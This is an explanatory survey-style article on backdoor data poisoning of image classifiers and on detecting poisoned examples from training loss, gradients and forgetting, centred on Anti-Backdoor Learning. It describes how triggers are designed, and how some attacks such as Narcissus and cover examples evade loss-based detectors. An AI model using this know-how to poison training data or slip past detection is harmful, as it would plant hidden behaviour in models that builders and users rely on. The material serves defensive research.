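# Detecting poisoned training examples from loss, gradients and forgetting during training

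## Poisoned training sets and what training records about each example

Backdoor poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the resulting model learns a hidden rule, called a backdoor, that links a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, to an output the attacker also chose. On inputs without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The risk arises wherever people train on data they did not make themselves. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, a market in which companies gather labelled data from many contributors, any of whom may be dishonest, and sell it to model builders. Some defences try to find the poisoned examples by measuring, during training, how quickly the model fits each example, how strongly the example changes the model's weights, and whether the model later forgets it.

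The public CIFAR-10 training set contains 50,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. An attacker could poison it by choosing 500 photographs that do not show airplanes, painting a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the lower right corner of each, and changing their labels to "airplane". Airplane is then the target class, and the poisoning rate, the share of the training set that is poisoned, is 1%. A model trained on this set learns to recognise the ten classes from the 49,500 clean images, and learns from the other 500 that a white square means airplane. When the attacker later paints the square on a photograph of a truck, the model outputs "airplane".

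Ordinary testing misses this because the test images don't contain the square. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack in *BadNets*, where they trained classifiers of handwritten digits with a single bright pixel as the trigger. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the classifiers gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of digits with the bright pixel. The second figure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports an attack success rate of 100% for a patch trigger on CIFAR-10. The poisoned model classified 93.8% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.1% for a model trained without poison.

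An attacker can succeed by poisoning much less than 1% of the training set. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added 57 pictures of faces wearing a particular pair of sunglasses to a face-recognition dataset of about 600,000 images, or roughly one in ten thousand. The trained model then identified more than 90% of test faces with those sunglasses as the person the attacker had chosen. The attacker did not know the model or the rest of the training data.

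### What attackers do to the data

The white square is the crudest design. Other designs change what a model must learn to fit a poisoned example, which may also change how that example behaves during training.

Patches and overlays are two settings of one formula, which Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write as

x′ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m

Here x is the clean image, p is the trigger pattern, m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The patch attack, usually called BadNets after the paper, sets m to 1 on the few pixels of the square and to 0 everywhere else. The overlay attack, usually called Blend, sets m to the same small value over the whole image. It comes from Chen and colleagues, who used a Hello Kitty picture and random noise as patterns. With m at 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel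 of brightness 250 becomes 130, so the pattern is faint.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends each poisoned image very slightly instead of adding content to it. The method shifts a coarse grid of points by fixed random amounts and smooths the shifts in between, so every poisoned image gets the same bend. Human inspectors mistook 38.6% of the warped images for untouched ones, against 8.7% for patched images. When Nguyen and Tran trained on warped images alone, the network learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping and ignored the bend itself, so they added images with a randomly disturbed bend and the correct label. In their experiments, 10% of the images carried the true bend and 20% the disturbed one.

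A sample-specific trigger differs from one poisoned image to the next. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes ISSBA, which uses a neural network to hide a short text string in each image as invisible noise that depends on the image. The "Dynamic" attack in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* trains a generator to make a different pattern for each image, and a pattern made for one image must not trigger the backdoor in another. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model still classified 88% of images correctly when they carried a pattern made for a different image.

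All of these attacks normally change the label, which makes them dirty-label attacks. A person checking the data can notice a frog labeled "airplane". Clean-label attacks avoid this by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, without changing the labels. SIG, for example, adds faint wave-like stripes. CL and Narcissus are also clean-label attacks, and Gao and colleagues describe Narcissus as an advanced one that defeats several detectors. Clean-label poison poses a problem for methods that monitor training because the labels are correct. The model can fit an image labeled "airplane" from the airplane it shows, and may rely little on the trigger.

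Attackers can also make a trigger work only on inputs from one class. This is a source-specific backdoor, which some papers call a partial backdoor, and TaCT is the standard example. A white square on a truck would yield "airplane", but the same square on a frog would yield "frog". To teach the model this exception, the attacker includes cover examples, which are images that carry the trigger and keep their correct label. The white square alone then no longer predicts the target class, so the model has to learn the combination of square and truck. *The "Beatrix'' Resurrections* (2022) points out that the poisoned images in such an attack still share one uniform trigger. Gao and colleagues stress that how a trigger looks and when it works are separate choices, so the same square can serve a universal or a source-specific backdoor.

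In the original BadNets, WaNet and Dynamic attacks, the attacker trained the model and handed it over finished. Studies of poison detection let the attacker control only the training data, so they test adapted versions of these attacks. Success rates may differ greatly between the two versions. On a dataset of traffic signs, WaNet succeeded on 98.8% of triggered images in its original paper and on 70.0% in the experiments of Qi and colleagues. Qi and colleagues deliberately chose low poisoning rates, which probably explains part of the gap.

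### What training leaves behind for each example

For each image, a classifier outputs a probability for every class. Training compares this output with the label using a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the label in the dataset. The loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.30 when p is 0.1, the same probability as blind guessing among ten classes.

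The gradient of the loss contains one number for each weight in the network, showing how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. Each training step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and training usually runs for many epochs.

The model trains on every example once per epoch, and the defender can record what happens each time. The table below illustrates this with invented data for a clean photograph of a truck with the label "truck" and a photograph of a frog that has a white square and the label "airplane".

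| Epoch | Clean truck: loss | Gradient length | Mark | Poisoned frog: loss | Gradient length | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 6.3 | wrong | 1.20 | 5.1 | right |
| 2 | 1.35 | 5.4 | wrong | 0.22 | 1.3 | right |
| 3 | 0.60 | 3.2 | right | 0.05 | 0.3 | right |
| 4 | 0.95 | 4.1 | wrong | 0.04 | 0.2 | right |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.8 | right | 0.02 | 0.1 | right |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.2 | right | 0.02 | 0.1 | right |

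A prediction is "right" when it matches the label in the dataset, even if an attacker chose that label, so the frog is marked right when the model classifies it as an airplane. A column of losses read from top to bottom is a loss trajectory. The truck's change from right to wrong at epoch 4 is a forgetting event. The frog is invented, and it settles sooner to reflect the assumption in many defences that models learn poison faster than clean data. This pattern alone doesn't prove that an example is poisoned, because an unusually easy clean photograph, such as an airplane against an empty sky, could produce much the same column.

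Recording the losses and marks takes almost no extra work, since training computes them anyway. Standard training needs only the average gradient over each batch, so computing a separate gradient for each image takes extra work. Storing these gradients also takes a lot of space. ResNet-18, the network in most of these experiments, has about 11.2 million weights, so one gradient for each of 50,000 images adds up to about 560 billion numbers per epoch. In practice, a defender keeps a summary, such as the gradient's length, or only the last layer's part of the gradient.

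Many older detectors ignore this record and inspect the finished model. A network turns each image into a vector of numbers, its latent representation, just before its final layer. Two well-known methods, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, train a model, collect these vectors for all images with the same label, and check whether they form two groups instead of one. In the running example, the two groups would be the 5,000 real airplanes and the 500 images of other things with a white square, all labeled "airplane". The two groups do not always appear. Qi and colleagues found that they blur when the poisoning rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, that their separation varies with the dataset, and that attackers can deliberately suppress it. Activation Clustering caught every poisoned CIFAR-10 image in their BadNets test and none in their TaCT test.

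Gao and colleagues describe such inspection as a snapshot and contrast it with information that builds up over time. The invented table shows why that information might help, since the two images have nearly the same loss at epoch 20 but their losses changed differently before then. Experiments are needed to establish whether real clean and poisoned images differ in this way consistently enough to sort them.

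### What the defender knows and wants

Most detection studies make similar assumptions about the attacker and the defender. The attacker alters the data first and then loses access to it. Qi and colleagues allow the attacker to alter up to half of the training set and to know the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the possible defences. The defender receives the dataset and can use it in any way, including training several models, recording what happens, or deliberately disrupting training to make poisoned and clean examples easier to tell apart. The defender does not know the trigger, the target class or the poisoning rate.

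The defender also does not know whether the dataset is poisoned, and a method that always discards the most suspicious examples will discard examples from a clean dataset too. In the same tests, Spectral Signatures removed 15% of a CIFAR-10 training set that contained no poison.

Some methods need a reserved clean set, a small collection of examples that the defender trusts. For CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues used between 250 and 2,000 images, too few to train a good classifier, and suggested that defenders could take and label such photographs themselves. Gao and colleagues object that data companies often have no trusted set. The objection is stronger for specialised data, such as medical scans, than for pictures of frogs and trucks. Most published evidence, however, comes from data for which a clean set is easy to collect. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on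 backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags by mistake. Suppose a detector flags 480 of the 500 poisoned images in the running case and 990 of the 49,500 clean ones. Its true positive rate is 96% and its false positive rate is 2%, but two thirds of the images it flags are clean. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to accuse a contributor, though hardly at all to someone who only wants to delete suspect images, because losing 990 clean photographs will barely reduce accuracy.

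Missing the 20 poisoned images may be the more harmful mistake. Qi and colleagues tested a detector that scans images for unusual frequencies against the Blend attack on CIFAR-10, and it removed 90.7% of the poisoned images. The trigger still worked 33.7% of the time on a new model trained on the remaining data.

Flagging poisoned examples differs from robust training, which seeks a safe model from data that still contains poison. Flagging produces a cleaned dataset on which anyone can train any model, while robust training produces one model, tied to one procedure, and is judged by that model's attack success rate and its accuracy on clean inputs. Some robust-training methods also start by isolating suspected examples, but they can work with far fewer of them. A method may isolate a small portion of the poison and then apply unlearning, which means training to raise the loss on those examples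 until the model no longer follows the rule it learned from them. A low attack success rate after unlearning doesn't show how much of the poison the method found or how many clean examples it wrongly flagged.

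## What theory says about how fast a trigger is learned

The usual reason to expect a model to learn poison faster than clean data is that the gradients of poisoned examples have more in common. Real airplanes differ in colour, angle and background, so a weight change that helps with one photograph may do little for the next. The 500 poisoned images in the running example share one white square and one label, so the square contributes to each image's gradient in the same direction, and these contributions add up. Whether this makes the model learn the trigger faster than the clean data depends on how strong the trigger is and how many images carry it.

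### A small worked example

The feature strengths in this example are invented. The classifier is logistic regression, which has one layer of weights, w, and here decides only whether an image is an airplane. The label y is +1 for "airplane" and −1 for everything else. The score for an image x is w·x, and the margin y(w·x) is positive when the score has the same sign as the label. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), so it falls as the margin rises.

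Suppose each image is a sum of orthogonal features, meaning that a weight change along one feature has no effect on the others. Each class, such as airplanes or frogs, has its own feature of strength b that all its images contain. Poisoned images also contain a trigger of strength a. Airplanes make up a fraction q of the training set, and poisoned images make up a fraction r.

The weights start at zero, where the gradient of each example's loss is −½yx, so the first step over the whole dataset moves the weights in proportion to the average of yx. Airplanes contribute q·b to that average along their class feature, and poisoned images contribute r·a along the trigger. The change in margin is proportional to this contribution times the feature's strength, so the class feature raises a clean airplane's margin in proportion to q·b², and the trigger raises a poisoned image's margin in proportion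 to r·a².

A poisoned frog is also harder to learn because it still looks like a frog. At a poisoning rate of 1%, if the attacker draws evenly from the nine other classes, about 56 of the 5,000 frogs have the label "airplane", and the remaining 4,944 teach the model that frogs are not airplanes. The frog feature therefore lowers the poisoned frog's margin in proportion to 0.098·b². The table sets q to 10% and b to 1, and leaves out the step size, which scales every margin equally.

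| Poisoning rate r | Trigger strength a | Clean airplane's margin | Trigger's contribution | Poisoned frog's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 | −0.088 |
| 1% | 3 | 0.100 | 0.090 | −0.008 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.152 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.100 | 0.025 | −0.075 |
| 0.1% | 15 | 0.100 | 0.225 | 0.125 |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the model learns the poisoned frog faster than the clean airplane only if the trigger is at least about 4.4 times as strong as a class feature. At 0.1%, the trigger must be at least about 14 times as strong. The example therefore predicts that weak triggers and low poisoning rates remove the speed advantage, and may reverse it.

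Strength here means the Euclidean norm of the change across all pixel values, so a faint trigger can be stronger than a more visible one. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a white square that changes 27 values by 0.5 each has a strength of 2.6, while a faint Blend pattern that changes all 3,072 values by only 0.06 has a strength of 3.3.

Other attack designs change the trigger's contribution to the margin. In a clean-label attack, the class feature and the trigger both favor the labeled class, so with a = 1 and r = 1% a poisoned airplane's margin is 0.110, slightly above the 0.100 of a clean one. Cover examples pull the trigger's weight in the opposite direction, and if they make up a share c of the data, the trigger's contribution falls to (r − c)·a². If every poisoned image has its own trigger, orthogonal to all the others, the triggers don't reinforce each other and each contributes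 only a²/50,000. A deep network might still find something that those triggers have in common, which this model cannot do.

### Theory about the trained model

Most published theory describes the model at the end of training. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes data that form two Gaussian clusters. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one cluster by a trigger of strength α and flips the labels. For a linear classifier and a small π, the attack's success depends on π·α², again the product of share and squared strength. An attacker who cuts the number of poisoned examples by a factor of 100 must therefore make the trigger ten times stronger for the same success.

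Seddik and Seddik then added a single quadratic unit that can respond to the trigger directly, as a simple stand-in for a network that learns its own features. The attack's success now depends on π·α⁴, so the same hundredfold cut in π can be offset by a trigger only about 3.2 times stronger. This suggests that the worked example overstates how strong a trigger must be in a real network. The calculation somewhat favors the attacker, however, because it fixes the unit in the direction that best detects the trigger. When they trained the direction by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum.

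*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in these models if it is strong enough. This is the extreme case of the trade-off between the share of poisoned examples and their strength.

Making the training trigger very strong can make the attack less successful. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the trigger in the training data while keeping the test-time trigger fixed. In logistic regression and similar models, attack success rises as the training trigger gets stronger, peaks and then declines. If the training trigger is very strong, a small weight on it is enough to fit the poisoned examples. Their gradients then vanish and the weight stops growing, so a weaker trigger at test time has little effect on the model's output.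 Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison and a trigger of 2 by 2 pixels.

The same mechanism should produce low loss and small gradients early in training, which many detectors look for. An attacker who can only show a faint trigger at test time, such as a small sticker on a road sign, therefore has a reason to avoid the trigger strengths that would make the poison easiest to spot.

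Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, came closer to a theory of speed. They put a weight β on the loss of the poisoned examples and trained the model to minimise

loss on clean examples + β × loss on poisoned examples + λ × penalty on complexity

A backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images as β, the weight on the poisoned examples in training, goes from 0 to 1. Its slope at β = 0 measures how readily a clean model would learn the backdoor. A steep curve means that a little weight on the poison is enough for the model to learn the backdoor. Every point on the curve is a separate, fully trained model, so the curve doesn't show whether the backdoor appears in epoch 2 or epoch 20.

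For simple classifiers that separate two classes, such as airplane and frog, the curves fell faster with more poison, a larger or more visible trigger, or a smaller complexity penalty λ. In some settings, the classifier stayed accurate on clean images and the backdoor mostly failed. The slope was less informative for deep networks, where the exact formula is unstable and Cinà and colleagues had to approximate it. A ResNet-18 trained for ten epochs had a slope of 0.9955, on a scale that ends at 1, at both 5% and 15% poisoning, but the backdoor worked on 42% of triggered images in one case and 88% in the other.

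### Why this does not settle the order of learning in deep networks

Logistic regression uses features that are fixed before training starts, but a deep network learns its features during training, so a and b have no fixed values. A trigger that is faint in the pixels may become strong in a later layer, or the reverse. Results about the weights that minimise the loss also don't describe how training reaches those weights.

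The theory also covers only some triggers. Seddik and Seddik assume that the attacker adds one fixed pattern to every poisoned image, as do Flynn and colleagues. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same assumption and proves upper and lower bounds on how a backdoored model performs on clean and triggered inputs. WaNet warps the image, so the change in pixel values depends on the image's content, and no single vector represents the trigger.

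Measurements suggest that the difference matters. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the internal vectors of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. Images with a BadNets patch or a Blend overlay quickly formed a separate cluster, while WaNet images stayed mixed with the clean ones early in training and separated later. This loosely fits the worked example, including the strength of the faint overlay, but clusters are only indirect evidence of how fast a trigger is learned. Liu and colleagues also had to inject noise into the network to make their estimates possible. Measured loss curves test the order in which triggers are learned more directly.

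### When a backdoor can exist at all

A trigger that a model learns slowly can still leave a working backdoor. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) studied when an attack is possible, regardless of how long learning takes. They defined memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of unusual inputs to which a type of model can give arbitrary labels while still classifying all ordinary data correctly. A successful attack exists if and only if this capacity is at least one for inputs carrying a permitted trigger.

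If a corner pixel is black in every ordinary scan of a handwritten digit, a linear classifier can put any weight on that pixel without changing its output on those scans. An attacker can use that weight for a trigger. More generally, if the data occupy only s of the d available dimensions, the capacity of a linear classifier is at least d − s. Manoj and Blum also describe a case with zero capacity, in which the data fill a solid convex region on both sides of the classifier's boundary and leave no unused direction.

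The number of poisoned examples the proof requires does not grow with the clean dataset. In the worked example, however, whether the trigger is learned early depends on the poisoned share of the data. If the defender adds clean images until the 500 poisoned ones make up 0.1% of the data, the trigger may lose its early lead, but the trained model can still contain the backdoor. The proof also assumes that training reaches zero error on the whole poisoned set, which a defender could prevent by stopping early or penalising complexity.

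Manoj and Blum also proved that removing enough poison to allow safe training is nearly equivalent to learning a safe model from poisoned data, so a method that solves one problem can, in principle, be used to solve the other. This holds when poisoned examples are a limited share of the data and the defender knows which kinds of trigger are possible, a stronger assumption than most detection studies make.

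### Triggers and natural features

Knowing exactly what a model learned early would not reveal whether an attacker planted it. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model towards "cat". A tennis ball has a similar effect on models trained on ordinary ImageNet data, without any attack.

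Suppose an attacker planted the cats with hats in one dataset, and another dataset happens to contain the same images naturally. A detector that sees only the data must return the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one. Khaddaj and colleagues support this claim with examples, not a formal proof. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) proves a related result, that any detector in its framework does no better than a random guess if the set of possible inputs is infinite. For a finite set, the paper gives a minimum training set size for any chosen error rate.

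The argument rules out a detector that works on every dataset against every attack. It still allows detectors that use extra information, such as a reserved clean set or a record of who contributed each image, and detectors whose assumptions hold. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that all existing defences make such assumptions, for example that poisoned images form a separate group inside the network or that the trigger is small. An attacker can try to violate these assumptions. Detectors that use loss, gradients or forgetting also rely on assumptions about how poisoned images differ from clean ones.

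| Signal | What the defender assumes | Clean data that could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss in early epochs | The trigger is easier to learn than almost any natural feature | Very plain images, such as an airplane against an empty sky |
| Shape of the whole loss curve | Poisoned examples follow a curve that few clean ones follow | A group of near-duplicates |
| Size or direction of gradients | Poisoned examples change the weights by an unusual amount or in a shared direction | A rare subgroup with one distinctive feature |
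| Number of forgetting events | The model forgets poisoned examples unusually rarely or unusually often | Easy images, or images with wrong labels |
| Fit that survives deliberate disruption | The trigger predicts the label without help from the rest of the image | A natural shortcut, such as the tennis ball |

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on images with that feature changes when one more such image is added to the training set. An effective backdoor trigger must have high strength at some number of poisoned images, because it has no effect on the model's output when no images are poisoned and determines that output when enough are.

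To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight attack set-ups on CIFAR-10, each network on a random half of the data. In seven set-ups, a randomly chosen poisoned image had a higher estimated strength than a randomly chosen clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, a dirty-label attack with a poisoning rate of 5%, the figure was 61%. Half of the data contained enough poisoned images for the networks to learn the trigger fully, so one more changed nothing. Training on random 30% portions instead raised the figure to 99%, but a defender who does not know the poisoning rate would not know how large a portion to use.

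## Early loss: examples that are learned first

Khaddaj and colleagues needed 100,000 networks per attack to estimate the strength of each example's features. Measuring early loss takes far less compute, because one ordinary training run already produces it. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) based the defence in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* on early loss, and many later methods extend that defence.

They began by measuring whether models learn poisoned examples first. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn, trained a small convolutional network (WideResNet-16-1) on each poisoned set, and plotted the average loss of the poisoned images and of the clean images. Six of the attacks were BadNets, Blend, Dynamic, SIG, CL and Trojan, which stamps a watermark-like pattern on the image. The other three, FC, DFST and LBA, are feature-space attacks, in which the attacker designs the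 poison around a network's internal vectors.

In all nine cases the poisoned loss fell much faster than the clean loss over the first few epochs, and after two epochs it was almost zero for every attack except SIG, FC and LBA. Li and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the rule, because the trigger predicts the label directly, while many clean images take a network several epochs to fit. They also call fast learning a requirement of any effective attack, since an attacker whose trigger is hard to learn would need many more poisoned examples. Their claim concerns attacks that people had tried by 2021. Manoj and Blum's results on when a backdoor can exist do not depend on how early the model learns it.

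The conditions also made the poison quicker to learn. In the logistic regression example above, a trigger must be about 4.4 times as strong as a class feature to be learned first when the poisoning rate is 1%, but only about 1.3 times as strong when it is 10%. Li and colleagues saw the same tendency on BadNets data with 1%, 5% and 10% poison, where the loss on poisoned examples fell faster at higher poisoning rates. They also trained without the random crops and flips commonly used on CIFAR-10, because these weaken the backdoor.

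For the two clean-label attacks, SIG and CL, some of the gap between the "poisoned" and "clean" curves could come from differences between classes. Ten per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 5,000 images, the size of one whole class. If that poisoning rate is taken literally, a clean-label attack puts the trigger on every image of the target class, so the "poisoned" curve describes one class and the "clean" curve the other nine.

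### Why deleting low-loss images fails

Stopping after about five epochs, deleting the images with the lowest loss and training again fails for two reasons, according to Li and colleagues. Their curves show average loss, so some poisoned images can still have a high loss, and attacks such as Trojan and Dynamic succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after about epoch 20 many clean images also have a low loss.

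Poisoned images can have a much lower average loss than clean ones even when a loss threshold can't cleanly separate the two groups. Suppose 450 of the 500 poisoned images in the running example have a loss of 0.02 after a few epochs, and the other 50 have a loss of 3.0. Suppose also that 2% of the 49,500 clean images are so plain that their loss is also 0.02, and the rest have a loss of 1.4. The average loss is then 0.32 for the poisoned images and 1.37 for the clean ones. A defender who deletes every image with a loss of 0.02 removes 450 poisoned images and 990 clean ones, and leaves 50 poisoned images in the data, which may be enough for the backdoor to survive.

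Gao and colleagues found this kind of overlap in what should be an easy case, a white square that works on images of any class, at a poisoning rate of 1%. In a VGG16 network, the average loss on poisoned images stayed below the average loss on clean images throughout training. They then plotted each image's whole loss trajectory as one point on a flat map using t-SNE, which tries to place similar trajectories close together. The poisoned points were scattered among the clean ones. Such maps can distort distances, so some rule might still separate the two groups, but the map shows that a clear gap between averages need not carry over to single images. Their detector, Telltale, transforms the trajectories before sorting them.

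### Holding the loss at a threshold

Li and colleagues' answer is to interfere with training so that clean images cannot reach a very low loss. For the first 20 epochs, they replace the usual loss ℓ of each example with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where γ is a threshold, which they set to 0.5. The sign function is +1 when ℓ is above the threshold and −1 when it is below. Since ℓ = −ln p, a loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the label a probability of about 61%. While the model is less confident than that, training proceeds as usual. Once the model passes 61%, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Li and colleagues call this local gradient ascent.

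The loss on a clean photograph of a truck should therefore hover around 0.5. The same rule applies to poisoned images, but according to Li and colleagues their loss drops so quickly that it gets past the threshold. The shape of cross-entropy probably helps keep it there. The gradient on the model's score for the label is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. An image that has already jumped to a probability of 99% receives a reversed gradient of 0.01, about 39 times weaker than at the threshold. One training step that strengthens the model's response to the trigger can push the loss of many poisoned images below the threshold at once, and the reversed gradient then does little to raise it again.

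The exact formula seems to matter little. Li and colleagues also tried flooding, an existing technique against overfitting that uses |ℓ − 0.5| + 0.5 as the loss. It worked about as well against four attacks, though slightly worse on Blend and Dynamic. This is expected, because the two formulas have the same gradient for a single example. Raising γ to 1.0 or 1.5 widened the gap between poisoned and clean loss but made training less stable.

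After epoch 20, the defender ranks all images by loss and isolates the lowest 1%, which for CIFAR-10 is 500 images. The network has learned the backdoor by this point, so finding some poisoned images does not make it safe. It first trains for another 60 epochs on the full dataset to recover its accuracy on clean images. In the last 20 epochs, it minimises

average loss on the remaining images − average loss on the isolated images

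The minus sign produces the unlearning step by making training raise the loss on the isolated images. At 10% poisoning, the remaining 49,500 images still include at least 4,500 poisoned ones, from which the model continues to learn the backdoor. Unlearning can still outweigh this because the formula averages the two groups separately. If all 500 isolated images are poisoned, they account for their group's entire average, while poisoned images make up only about 9% of the other group's, so the push to unlearn the trigger starts out roughly 11 times as strong as the push to learn it.

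This also suggests that the method should weaken as more of the dataset is poisoned. The advantage shrinks to about two to one when 50% is poisoned, and to about 1.4 to one at 70%. In the experiments, the attack success rate after the defence rose from 27.3% at 50% poisoning to 62.3% at 70% for Blend, and from 25.7% to 69.4% for Dynamic. The rate for BadNets stayed at 5%.

Unlearning works quickly once the isolated set is good. The published code for *Anti-Backdoor Learning* includes a log of one unlearning run on a network with a BadNets-style backdoor. The attack success rate was 99.99% at the start, 47.1% after one pass and 0.5% after five, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82.8% to 81.9%.

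### What the isolated set contains

To see what the threshold contributes, Li and colleagues measured the purity of the isolated set, the share of its images that are poisoned. They used BadNets at a poisoning rate of 10% and isolated the 1% of images with the lowest loss after epoch 20. Setting γ to 0 reduces the formula to ordinary training.

| Dataset | Isolated images | Purity, ordinary training | Purity, γ = 0.5 |
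|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 26% | 100% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | about 390 | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset (12 classes) | about 120 | 21% | 100% |

Picking images at random would give a purity of about 10%, so on CIFAR-10, low loss after ordinary training was only 2.6 times better than chance at finding one of the most visible triggers. The loss on poisoned images had been near zero since epoch 2, but by epoch 20 many clean images also had near-zero loss, and tiny differences determined which 500 images ranked lowest. The test doesn't show what a defender would have found at epoch 2 or 5, when the average losses of poisoned and clean images were further apart.

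*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports better results with ordinary training. Most of the low-loss examples in its experiments were poisoned, although some clean ones ended with losses just as low. The paper ranks examples by a different loss function, which may partly explain the difference.

At 10% poisoning, even if all 500 isolated images are poisoned, the true positive rate is only 10%, because the dataset holds 5,000 poisoned images. When Li and colleagues deleted those 500 images and trained a new network on the rest, the attack success rate was still 100%. They then isolated 20% of the dataset and retrained without those 10,000 images, which lowered the attack success rate to 11.2%, with 86.0% accuracy on clean images. At least half of the deleted images were clean, however, so Anti-Backdoor Learning is of little use for producing a cleaned dataset.

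The defence did well as a robust training method in the original tests. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 before and after the defence, with 500 images isolated in every case. For the first six attacks, Li and colleagues reported the results at the 1% setting.

| Attack | 10% poison: before | After | 1% poison: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 3.0% | 99.5% | 3.0% |
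| Trojan | 100% | 3.8% | 97.1% | 3.2% |
| Blend | 100% | 16.2% | 99.5% | 8.6% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 18.5% | 99.9% | 13.4% |
| SIG | 99.5% | 0.1% | 62.1% | 0.01% |
| CL | 99.8% | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| FC | 88.5% | 0.1% | | |
| DFST | 99.8% | 5.3% | | |
| LBA | 99.1% | 0.1% | | |

A tenth attack, CBA, which builds its trigger by combining features of existing classes, still succeeded 29.8% of the time. Across all ten attacks, the defence cut the average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. The best of three older defences cut it only to 20.4%, even though it had a set of clean images.

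Li and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks are easier to catch, because models learn them faster, but their results only partly fit this. How fast a model learned the poison did not predict how well the defence removed it. Loss fell most slowly for SIG, FC and LBA, yet the defence almost eliminated all three attacks. Blend and Dynamic reached near-zero loss within two epochs, but their success rates after the defence were two of the highest in the table. Li and colleagues suspect that triggers like Blend, which mix with the whole image, resemble patterns in clean data and are therefore harder to isolate and unlearn.

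The method always isolates 1% of the data, so on a clean dataset it unlearns several hundred unpoisoned images. This lowered accuracy modestly, by 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on the traffic signs and 1.6 on the ImageNet subset.

### Attacks that reverse the order

The main objection is that for some attacks the model learns the clean images first. Gao and colleagues trained a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of white square as before, but made the backdoor source-specific. The loss curves for clean and poisoned images overlapped, and the poisoned loss was often higher. This fits the task, because a network has to recognise trucks before it can learn that a white square matters only on a truck.

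Narcissus, a clean-label attack, completely reversed the pattern of poisoned examples being learned first. It needs to poison only 0.05% of the training set, or 25 images in CIFAR-10. In a ResNet-18, the loss on poisoned examples stayed above the loss on clean ones throughout training. The logistic regression example predicts the opposite for clean-label poison. The mismatch may arise because the attack's added noise makes the object in the picture harder to recognise, an effect the example leaves out.

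Such a reversal undermines the first step of Anti-Backdoor Learning. The 500 images with the lowest loss would be mostly clean, and the defender would then unlearn them. The curves summarise each group, so a few of the 25 poisoned images might still have had very low losses. But even if all 25 had the lowest losses, the other 475 isolated images would be clean.

An attacker can also weaken the signal with cover examples. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared the losses under a strong backdoor with those under a weak one that included cover examples. The network fitted the poison first under the strong backdoor, but fitted the clean images first under the weak one. They attribute this reversal to conflicting supervision, the same effect that shrinks the trigger's contribution in the logistic regression example. They expect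 the same problem with small triggers and low poisoning rates, and note that it also affects several later defences that start by separating out low-loss examples.

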